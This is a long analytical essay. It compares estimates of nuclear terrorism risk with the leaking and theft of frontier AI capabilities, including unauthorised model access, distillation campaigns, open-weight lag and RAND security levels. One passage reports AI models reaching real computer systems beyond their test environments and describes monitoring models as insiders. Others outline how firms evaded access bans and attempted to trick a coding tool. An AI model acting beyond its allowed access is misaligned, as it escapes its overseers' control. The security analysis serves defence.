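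No terrorist nuclear explosion has happened in the 20 years since Bunn published his model. Under his numbers, the probability of 20 quiet years was

0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.50

If Bunn's estimate was right, the probability of 20 quiet years was about 50 percent, so they barely count against it. Some analysts in 2006 put the risk at 1 percent over ten years, which would make the probability about 98 percent. A reader who found the two estimates equally believable in 2006 should now give Bunn's a weight of about one-third and the lower one two-thirds, which is a real shift but a small one for two decades of evidence.

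Conditions also changed. The United States and its allies killed or captured many of al-Qaeda's leaders, and there is little public evidence that Islamic State worked seriously on nuclear weapons. If Bunn's model assumed one capable group instead of two and kept its other numbers, the chance of 20 years without a nuclear terrorist attack would be 71 percent. The model's estimate could therefore have been right in 2006 but too high for later years.

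Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to judge how much an absence of events can show. If an event has the same chance p of happening every year, the probability of seeing none in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule gives the value of p at which that probability drops to 5 percent, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. When p is small, this value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

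Twenty quiet years are therefore compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 15 percent. If one counts from 1990, about when Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda were taking shape, the upper limit for 36 quiet years is 8 percent. If one counts from the first bombs in 1945, the limit is almost 4 percent, which still does not exclude Bunn's 3.4 percent. Bunn would reject 1945 as a starting point anyway, since he thought there may have been no capable group before the late 1980s.

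The rule gives only an upper limit, so the actual chance may be lower than 15 percent. It also assumes that the chance stays constant and that somebody would notice the event. People would notice a nuclear explosion, but the sale of a kilogram of uranium could go unnoticed. After thirty years without a confirmed kilogram-scale seizure, the rule puts an upper limit of about one in ten on the yearly chance of such a seizure, but it puts no limit on the chance of a theft.

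The known attempts give even less to go on. If all six in Bunn's upper count failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 39 percent. (The shortcut gives 50 percent, because it becomes inaccurate when n is this small.)

### Whether the risk can have a number

Some critics think it is a mistake to estimate such probabilities at all. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, distinguish probabilities based on counts, as with road accidents, from those that express an expert's degree of belief. The second kind can still be useful if the expert has seen enough similar events to calibrate on. They argue that nuclear terrorism is a "virtual risk", a term from the risk researcher John Adams, because there are too few comparable events for anyone's belief to be well calibrated. As evidence, they cite published estimates that differ by up to nine orders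 of magnitude.

The spread partly reflects a mismatch in time periods. Downes and Hobbs take their highest figure, more than one in two, from the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and treat it as a yearly probability, but Bunn cites Allison's estimate as covering a decade. The difference matters greatly when testing the estimate against history, because the chance of 20 quiet years would be about one in a million at one in two per year, but one in four at one in two per decade.

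Their lowest figure, one in three billion, comes from the political scientist John Mueller, the best-known sceptic. Mueller listed 20 barriers that a group would have to overcome and assumed it had a one-in-three chance at each. Multiplying those chances together gives about one in 3.5 billion, which is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, not the chance of an attack in a given year.

Mueller and Bunn use the same method but disagree about how hard the average barrier is. If Bunn's 5.6 percent per attempt were spread over 20 equal barriers, a group would have an 87 percent chance of passing each one. Mueller thinks the chance is about 33 percent. At 50 percent per barrier, the chance of passing all 20 is about one in a million, and at 90 percent it is 12 percent. Nobody can observe the chances for individual barriers directly, and a small change in each greatly changes the result.

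Mueller's figure is probably much too low, because the chances of passing each barrier are not independent. A group that has passed ten barriers has shown that it has money, skill and discipline, so its chance at the eleventh is better than an average group's. Splitting the task into more steps also lowers the overall estimate unless the analyst raises the chance for each step to compensate. Bunn's three broad steps avoid much of this problem, though each step can fail in many ways.

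Downes and Hobbs also object to how such models treat terrorists. The models use event trees, which engineers developed to study failures in machines such as nuclear reactors. Unlike machine parts, terrorists change their behaviour in response to security measures. When airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorist groups turned to hostage-taking and assassination, which killed as many civilians. They add that the analyst has to supply the probability that a group will choose the black market, although a good model of terrorists should predict that choice. Downes and Hobbs misread Bunn's 0.3 for the black market as a yearly probability, when it is the share of attempts that take that route.

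The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a review for the US government, was more cautious. It noted that there are few data on actual cases, though there is a good deal of evidence on terrorism in general and some on past attempts to get nuclear weapons. It also noted that there is no internationally agreed method for assessing the threat. Panels reporting in 2006, 2011 and 2013 had largely concluded that analysts could not use risk assessment methods to model an adversary's intentions, but a 2016 panel accepted that risk assessments could include them.

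The review also warns against relying on the record alone, without models. In 1986 American intelligence agencies judged that a few terrorist groups could make a nuclear bomb but that limits on their behaviour made it unlikely. That view, based largely on what terrorists had done so far, prevailed for about 15 years, until the attacks of 11 September 2001 showed that some groups wanted to kill as many people as they could.

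### Using the model to compare policies

Bunn had conceded much of this before his critics wrote. He opens his article by saying that nobody can calculate the risk reliably, and he invites readers to use their own numbers. He meant the model to make assumptions explicit and to compare policies. Downes and Hobbs accept that use and credit him with breaking an intractable question into smaller ones that people can argue about.

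A comparison of policies can hold even when the estimate of total risk is far off. Bunn considers a programme of better locks and guards that halves the success rate of insider and outsider thefts, cuts the success rate of black-market attempts by 40 percent and deters a fifth of all attempts. The chance of acquiring material falls from 0.20 to 0.111 per attempt, and the number of attempts falls from 0.6 to 0.48 a year, so the ten-year risk drops from 29 to 14 percent. The yearly risk falls by about 56 percent, and it would fall by nearly the same proportion if the chance of making a working bomb were 0.004 instead of 0.4.

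The comparison depends on which routes terrorists take. If they relied only on theft, the programme would cut the yearly risk by about 60 percent. If they relied only on states, it would cut the risk by about 20 percent, because site security cannot stop a government from handing material over. The record of states declining to supply such weapons therefore supports spending on site security, even for someone who rejects the model's numbers.

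The objection about adaptation can also be tested in the model. If every group responded to the upgrades by switching to the easiest remaining route, insider theft, with a 0.15 chance of success, the ten-year risk would fall only to about 19 percent instead of 14. That would reduce the programme's benefit by about a third.

Bunn acknowledged that groups might also respond by recruiting more people, buying better weapons and planning more cleverly, and that nobody knows how much they could improve. His model doesn't capture this improvement, because its chances of success stay fixed until the analyst changes them. If a group improved enough to restore its old chances of theft, the new locks would only have delayed it.

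## Leaks of advanced AI capabilities so far

Advanced AI is too new for anyone to estimate its leak rate, as researchers have tried to do for bomb material. Companies have had to guard advanced models for only about four years, and the public record consists of a few incidents and some disputed accusations.

### Who holds the models and how they get out

American companies, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, hold the strongest models, known as frontier models. Governments buy access to these models, test some for dangerous abilities and restrict exports of the chips that run them. But governments seldom have the legal power to decide who else may use a model, so most of the losses described here are not strictly leaks of a state-held capability. These losses still matter because companies now guard abilities, such as finding zero-day flaws, that a few years ago belonged mainly to intelligence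 agencies and their contractors.

Somebody who copies a model's weights can run it on their own computers, out of the developer's sight, and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Access through another person's account lasts only until the company closes the account. Distillation, or training a new model on a stronger model's answers, gives the copier a model of its own, though usually one weaker than the original. Stolen research ideas, such as a training method, help only a firm with the computing power and engineers to apply them. The developer or a rival can also publish weights on purpose, and nobody can then take them back.

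People with authorised access have already leaked model weights and stolen trade secrets. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week somebody posted it online for anyone to download. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral posted one of Mistral's models online. Neither model was as capable as the best models at the time. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied files about the company's AI chips and data centres while setting up a business in China.

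### Unauthorised users of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. In tests, the model had found thousands of zero-day flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and written working exploits. Anthropic staff with no security training had asked it for exploits in the evening and received them by morning. The company gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations, so they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable tool. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports these details.

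Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. The group gathers information about unreleased AI models on Discord, a chat service. One member worked for a contractor of Anthropic and had access to a vendor's computer environment. The group then guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for earlier models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that the guess drew on information hackers had previously taken from Mercor, a startup that helps companies train AI.

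Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the activity had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment, and it does not appear to have published the results of the investigation. The rest of the account depends on one unnamed person and material that person showed Bloomberg.

The source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026), which are good evidence that the group could use the model. However, a demonstration cannot show what the group had done with it before. The source said that the members had not used it for hacking, and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes their tasks as harmless. Nobody has reported any misuse, but the main assurance that there was none comes from somebody close to the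 group.

As far as anyone has reported, the group never had the model's weights, so Anthropic could end the leak by shutting off the group's access. But that would not recover anything the model had already written, and an exploit saved to a user's computer would keep working until someone fixed the flaw.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also argued that if a random online group had got in, China must have done so already. That is a guess, because the group relied on a member's inside access, which an intelligence service might or might not have had. His point about the number of people with access is sounder, since each added organisation brings more employees and suppliers whom Anthropic cannot supervise.

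### Distillation campaigns

To distil a model, a developer sends it a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains another model on the pairs. If the answers include the reasoning behind them, the new model can learn the method as well as the result. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about firms that distil a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of use.

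OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese firms of this in early 2026. Anthropic said about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said such campaigns let foreign firms release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

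The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The three agencies (CISA is the civilian cybersecurity agency) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in millions of exchanges with American models since at least late 2024.

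The agencies described how the firms got around bans on Chinese users. Some requests went through cloud providers or through services that resell access to many models and remove details about the user. Others went through "transfer stations", grey-market intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions that their firms had bought in bulk. When an American company blocked one path, software automatically switched to another. MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

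The most consequential accusation is that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 became public in early June 2026, and Kimi K3 was in wide use by early September. If the agencies are right, Moonshot collected the data, trained on it and released the result within about three months.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies dated DeepSeek's campaign from late 2024 to mid-2025, but the models they said it targeted include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. The campaign may have lasted longer than they wrote, since DeepSeek released another version of its V3 model in December. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download from OpenAI, so Moonshot had no need to evade any controls. These look more like careless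 drafting than invention, but they are a reason not to rely on any single entry.

China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions. The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless but defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. DeepSeek had answered a narrower charge in 2025, when its researchers told reviewers for Nature that its R1 model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

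The agencies said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which does not mean it directed them. If the firms acted for themselves, they are non-state actors under the definition used for the earlier cases. If they acted for Beijing, the capability leaked from one state's companies to another state.

### From a rival's laboratory to anyone's computer

Distillation does not immediately help criminal groups, because it requires a laboratory, a great deal of computing power and engineers who have trained large models before. The wider danger comes when a rival developer copies a frontier capability, or catches up independently, and then publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. The capability can then reach the public without anyone breaking into the original developer's systems, and publishing the weights may be legal.

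Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026 and had released its weights by early November on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page there lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in the weights. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes if compressed to half a byte each. No home computer can run a model that large, but a group with some money could rent servers that can.

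People need much less skill to use a published model than to make one, because the weights contain most of what the model learned in training. Much the same was true of the criminals who used the Coruna kit.

Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that people can remove the guardrails from models whose weights are public. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured its new model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights. By Moonshot's account, leaving cyberattack material out of training cut the score on one hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The earlier K3 had scored 33 percent, so the public still received a much more capable hacking tool.

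When a browser maker fixes a flaw, the code for the fix often becomes public before users get the update, and an attacker who understands the fix can work out the flaw. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in October 2026 that another published model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, could turn such fixes to Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The finding appears in Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models*. Patching has been the main remedy for stolen hacking tools, and this ability shortens the time users have to install a patch.

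### How far behind the published models are

The delay determines how much time defenders have between a new capability's appearance and its general availability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open-weight model's score on a common index and found the day when a publicly available proprietary model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days after Fable's release. No open-weight model had scored higher by 3 December 2026, so the delay had grown to 93 days. It will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears, then fall again.

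Epoch AI's estimates are similar for general ability. It put the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026. The lag for hacking skills is longer. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, Semafor reported in August.

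The delay may be longer because American companies block many requests for help with attacks. Copiers cannot learn from answers they don't receive, so distillation may pass on a model's general skills better than its dangerous ones. Some publishers also withhold hacking skills, as Moonshot did.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not, so the secret tests are probably the better guide. Raschka's figure of 93 days may therefore understate how far behind open-weight models are.

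He also measures the lag from a model's public release, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For a withheld model like Mythos Preview, a published model of equal ability could arrive considerably more than three months after its creation. If the lag in hacking skills stays near half a year, restricting such a model gives defenders about six months, and perhaps longer, to repair their software.

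### How much of the catching up is copying

The American agencies called distillation "the critical core" of the six firms' development, not a supplement to it. The public evidence does not establish this.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, came out in July 2024, months before the agencies say the campaigns began. By Raschka's count, it was only 71 days behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's R1, one of the models the agencies say benefited, was 130 days behind. A well-funded laboratory can evidently stay close to the frontier without such campaigns, for example by using published research and hiring talent.

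DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1 percent of that. But a few billion tokens of a better model's work could still matter a great deal in the later stages of training, which teach a model to reason and carry out tasks, because developers use far smaller sets of carefully chosen examples in those stages. DeepSeek accounted for under 1 percent of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, though, which suggests that copying Claude was not central to its work. It may have relied more on other companies' models.

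Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December, about three months further back than Moonshot's. Copying could explain Moonshot's advantage, but so, equally well, could engineers who are better at this kind of work. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that firms that distil American models can never get ahead of them. That would be true of a firm that did nothing else, but Maier reports that Moonshot gave K3.1 Pro much more training of its own, across hundreds of kinds of task.

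The direct way to measure how much distillation helped the Chinese firms would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data and compare the results. Nobody outside the firms can do that, and no firm has published such a comparison. The most reasonable interpretation for now is that distillation saved the firms time and money, and that without it they would still have followed the frontier, but further behind. If so, stopping every distillation campaign would let American companies slow the two-step route but not close it.

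### No confirmed theft of frontier weights

No company or government appears to have publicly confirmed that anyone has stolen the weights of a frontier model. How reassuring this is depends on who the thief would be.

A thief who wanted attention or money from many buyers would probably have published or advertised the weights, and researchers would have recognised the model quickly, as they did with LLaMA. The lack of public reports is therefore good evidence that no frontier model has leaked in this way. It is weak evidence against theft by a foreign intelligence service, which would keep its copy secret. RAND researchers who ranked levels of security for model weights treated the most capable states as the hardest attackers to stop.

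The victim might not know about the theft either, as the CIA found with Vault 7. The agency's upper estimate of the data Schulte took is about six times the size of the uncompressed Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a model's large file size does not guarantee that anyone will notice its theft.

A company that detects a breach may not disclose it publicly. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI staff discussed their work and stole details about the design of its technology, but not the models themselves. Executives told employees that April but did not tell the public or the police, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and no customer data had been stolen. The incident became public in July 2024, when The New York Times reported it.

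Even perfect detection would leave wide limits after so short a history. If the yearly chance of a theft somewhere in the industry had been constant, four years without one would still be compatible, at the usual 5 percent threshold, with a chance as high as 53 percent a year. With imperfect detection the silence counts for less. Suppose somebody thought it as likely as not that a theft had happened, and that a theft would have a 30 percent chance of becoming public by now. The silence should lower their estimate only from 50 percent to

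0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41 percent

The 30 percent figure is only an illustration, but the public learned of both the OpenAI intrusion and the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview because somebody talked to a reporter.

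## Which safeguards carry over to AI, and which do not

Nobody outside the AI companies can rule out that a foreign state already has a copy of a frontier model. A company that wants to prevent or at least detect this kind of theft can borrow safeguards that governments developed for uranium, pathogens, missiles and exploits. Some work almost unchanged for AI, and a few work better than they did for uranium. Safeguards that rely on noticing that the stolen item is gone, or on recovering it, fail completely.

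### Counting and guarding the copies

Material accounting cannot detect that someone has copied a model's weights, so a company has to track who opened the files, which machines received them and how much data left the network.

The size of a frontier model helps with this. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, points out that files of several terabytes are easier to monitor than small ones. A company can cap the rate at which data leaves the computers that hold the weights, which gives it something like the radiation detector at a plant gate. Through a connection capped at 100 megabits per second, roughly the speed of home broadband, copying the uncompressed weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would take

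5.6 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁸ bits per second ≈ 448,000 seconds

or a little over five days. A thief who compressed them to a quarter of that size would need about 31 hours. Customers mostly receive text, which takes up little space, so a tight cap need not get in their way.

A cap on outbound network traffic has the same weakness as the loss allowance that Smirnov exploited at Luch. A thief could send a model out in pieces too small to raise an alarm, so the company has to add up the traffic over months. The cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying a model out on a portable drive, which Peter Williams used to take exploits from Trenchant.

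Smirnov had to handle uranium powder to do his job, but most work with a model does not require anyone to read the full set of weights. Software can run the model and return only its answers, so RAND suggests keeping the weights behind an interface that resists copying.

Moving material to fewer sites was the most dependable nuclear safeguard, but it is harder to apply to AI. A commercial model has to be available to customers around the clock, so its weights are stored on many servers, some of which belong to cloud companies. Anthropic expects theft to become harder to stop, partly because new computing centres keep opening with uneven security, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report. Anthropic also expects attackers to improve faster than defences. As it closes other routes to copying a model's capabilities, such as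 distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company cut the number of staff and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

A company also needs to know which models it has. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, recommends a full inventory of models that companies use only internally, including versions without safety restrictions, versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, and versions tuned for hacking. Any of these could be more dangerous than the public product if stolen, and some may never undergo a safety evaluation. Fort Detrick similarly held samples it had not recorded.

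### Insiders, suppliers and the models themselves

Camp proposed a second person in the room as the remedy for Smirnov's thefts, and that safeguard has carried over to AI almost unchanged. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to model weights, one of ten controls in its August report. The Trenchant case showed that the second person has to be independent of the first.

Checks on suppliers have lagged behind. Anthropic uses about 50,000 contractors to rate and correct its models' answers. Their own employers screened them, not Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. From May 2025 to April 2026, the contractors' traffic ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging of what they would have flagged. Anthropic did not know about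 the problem for eleven months. It later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

Like Trenchant and the CIA, Anthropic learned of a breach from an outsider, who told it in April 2026 that a few contractors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to the company's models. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. This was probably the breach that Bloomberg reported, although the two accounts differ on how the group got in. Once it knew, Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes, and nobody had reached the weights.

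An AI agent may find a way past its controls, a danger with no precedent in the earlier cases. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests, because an outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment was connected to the internet. In separate tests, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave the models internet access, and ten of 122 runs led to actions against real targets. Nobody has reported that any of these models copied its own weights.

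Companies therefore have to watch their models much as they watch their staff. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a target of January 2027 for central records of all the company's critical development work, which AI would search for worrying behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)". Anthropic's monitoring still falls short of this. According to the blogger's summary, the incidents in hacking tests all involved one type of traffic, and Anthropic's monitors had sampled only 0.2 percent of it.

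### Letting customers use a model without handing it over

Once the rockets have shipped, an arms exporter has only the buyer's written promise to rely on. An AI company can enforce its conditions because it can sell the use of a model and keep the weights. Anthropic offers one set of weights as both Fable 5, which has broad filters, and Mythos 5, which has fewer filters and is available only by invitation. It can also cut off a customer who breaks the terms. Washington had similar leverage over Syrian rebels because it rationed their anti-tank missiles, but a rebel commander who was cut off could keep the missiles he already had. An AI customer who loses access keeps only the answers the model has already given.

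Inspection after delivery also has a counterpart in AI. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests that each seem harmless. Customers whose agreements had ruled out any storage may object.

The weak point is distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told the US Congress that distillation transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that rivals are copying. To hinder distillation, Anthropic now gives customers a summary of its model's reasoning instead of the original, and a smaller model paraphrases many of the remarks the main model makes between steps. In Anthropic's tests, these defences clearly reduced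 the programming and hacking skill that other models gained from training on its output, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

### After a leak

Buying back stolen model weights, as the CIA did with Stinger missiles, would gain nothing because the seller could keep a copy. Destroying files has the same flaw, as the Swiss government found with the Tinner family's computers.

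A shortage of chips probably would not stop a thief from running one copy of a stolen model. Ten data-centre chips with about 140 gigabytes of memory each could hold Kimi K3.1 Pro in compressed form, and forty could hold the full version, not counting working memory. A criminal group could probably rent that many without attracting notice. But a shortage would limit how many copies could run at once, and so how many targets an attacker could pursue in parallel. It would also make it hard to train a successor.

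Tracing a leaked model would work about as well as tracing rockets does. Researchers can often recognise a published model from its behaviour, but that does not show which copy leaked. A company could give each copy its own mark by altering a few of its numbers, though a thief with two copies could find the marks by comparing them.

Patching is the most effective remedy for stolen hacking tools, but it cannot disable a stolen model, which does not depend on any one flaw. Defenders can only repair the software it would attack, which is why Anthropic gave software makers early access to Mythos Preview. Some researchers told Fortune (2026) that smaller, openly available models may already be able to do much of what Mythos can. If so, the head start was shorter than it looked. Defenders also have less time to repair each flaw. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the interval between the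 discovery of a flaw and a confirmed exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study gives companies and governments a common scale for security. It sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defines a level of security to match each one. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts, including staff from AI companies and national security agencies.

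| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking services |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those services |

RAND writes that a level 4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations. For level 5, the highest level, it writes only that one could plausibly claim the system can likely thwart top-priority state operations.

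The scale covers only weights. A thief who learns how a company trains its models can save years of work, and that knowledge is much harder to guard than weights, which are a large file in known places. It exists in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a single conversation can give it away. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale to research ideas and identified 44 routes by which they could leak. The experts consulted for the paper rated recruiting staff as spies, and other methods that involve no hacking, as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. Careless employees may also reveal something in a conference talk.

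Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person and each computer access to only part of the information. The first two levels require little more than good ordinary practice, and the third adds programmes to detect insider threats. Levels 4 and 5 require isolated facilities shielded against stray electronic signals, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of this may be impossible without a government's help.

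The Soviet biological weapons programme worked in a similar way, and its secrecy made its knowledge harder to transfer. But it also controlled every part of its scientists' working lives, whereas AI researchers can resign and join a competitor. A company that imposed such rules might therefore lose the people whose knowledge it wanted to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2.

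### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3, which should stop most criminals but not a skilled team working for a government (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither had fully reached level 3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and that somebody should require them to.

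Anthropic objected that RAND made its assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The objection is partly fair, because outsiders cannot see how well the controls work. The public version of Anthropic's August report redacts the caveats on six of its ten controls and does not show which six. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic has adopted at least one measure that RAND reserves for level 4, allowing only approved programs to run. But an attacker needs only one way in, so a few stronger controls do not raise a whole company to the next level.

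Anthropic and its reviewers largely agree about state hackers. Anthropic wrote in August that it had designed its protections against criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. It listed sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-day exploits, as out of scope, and added that no frontier developer was protected against these threats. Since RAND's level 3 is supposed to stop insiders, Anthropic's account is consistent with a rating just below level 3.

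Improving security takes a lot of staff and time. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. In May it doubted that it could move its work onto isolated networks within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had done little work on the physical security to match. It aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. But it also thinks its AI could plausibly do the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027, which would make the model weights far more valuable to steal.

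### Whether to treat AI like fissile material

If companies cannot yet keep out the best hackers, governments have to decide how much effort to put into containing dangerous capabilities and how much into preparing for their spread.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments keep dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals much as they have kept bomb material from them. Its closest parallel is between uranium and AI chips. Both are physical, hard to make and produced by very few factories, so governments can license sales, track where the goods go and check that they are still there. The paper also recommends strong security for model weights and safeguards built into the models.

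Their best evidence is the nuclear record. Nobody is known to have built a bomb from stolen material, thefts have become rare, and removing the material permanently ended the risk at some sites. Also, only companies with very large stocks of chips have trained frontier models so far.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at Georgetown University, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that the first developers to reach a capability spend heavily on it, but the cost then falls until many others can afford it. Stopping them all would require ever more intrusive control over who may own computers and software. She proposes using the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare defences.

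The trend in the computing power needed for training supports her. The amount of U-235 that a bomb needs has not changed much since 1945, but the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. If the trend held, it would halve six times in four years, and a model that takes 64,000 chips to train today would take about 1,000. A rule that tracked only large purchases would then miss more and more of the groups able to build it.

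Attack methods also spread. In November 2025 Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out attacks with little human help. By September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, was working this way. Free software now provides much of what attackers need to do this.

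Toner's plan has a weakness too. A buffer helps only if people use it, and many hospitals had not installed the patch that would have stopped WannaCry. Open-weight models lag about half a year behind in hacking, which is enough time for Apple or Microsoft to repair its software but may not be for a small water company. In August 2026 more than 100 signatories of an open letter warned of a "limited window" to strengthen defences, CBS News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. Vaccines and outbreak-detection systems take even longer, so the case for containment is stronger for models that could help make biological weapons than for those that can hack.

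Each side also needs part of the other's plan. If a thief publishes a stolen model on the day its developer finishes it, there is no buffer, so Toner's approach depends on the security that Hendrycks and his co-authors want. That security will not contain dangerous models indefinitely if costs keep falling. The two sides mainly disagree about what to do once hundreds of groups can afford a dangerous model. On the evidence so far, Toner is more likely to be right about the long run, and containment is worth paying for mainly because it delays the spread.

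### Two tests in late 2026

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro tested whether a developer can publish a model without its most dangerous skill. Filtering cyberattack material out of the training data reduced the model's gain over the earlier K3 on a hacking test by only about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48.

The filtering may have achieved so little because much of hacking is ordinary programming applied to somebody else's software. Filtering looks more promising for biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material relevant to biological weapons from a small model's training data. The model stayed ignorant of the subject even after 10,000 steps of further training designed to teach it, although it could still use such information when somebody supplied it in a prompt. Filtering resembles the protection on Libya's SA-24 missiles, which lacked the part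 needed to fire them from the shoulder, but anyone with enough data and chips can try to teach the model what Moonshot left out.

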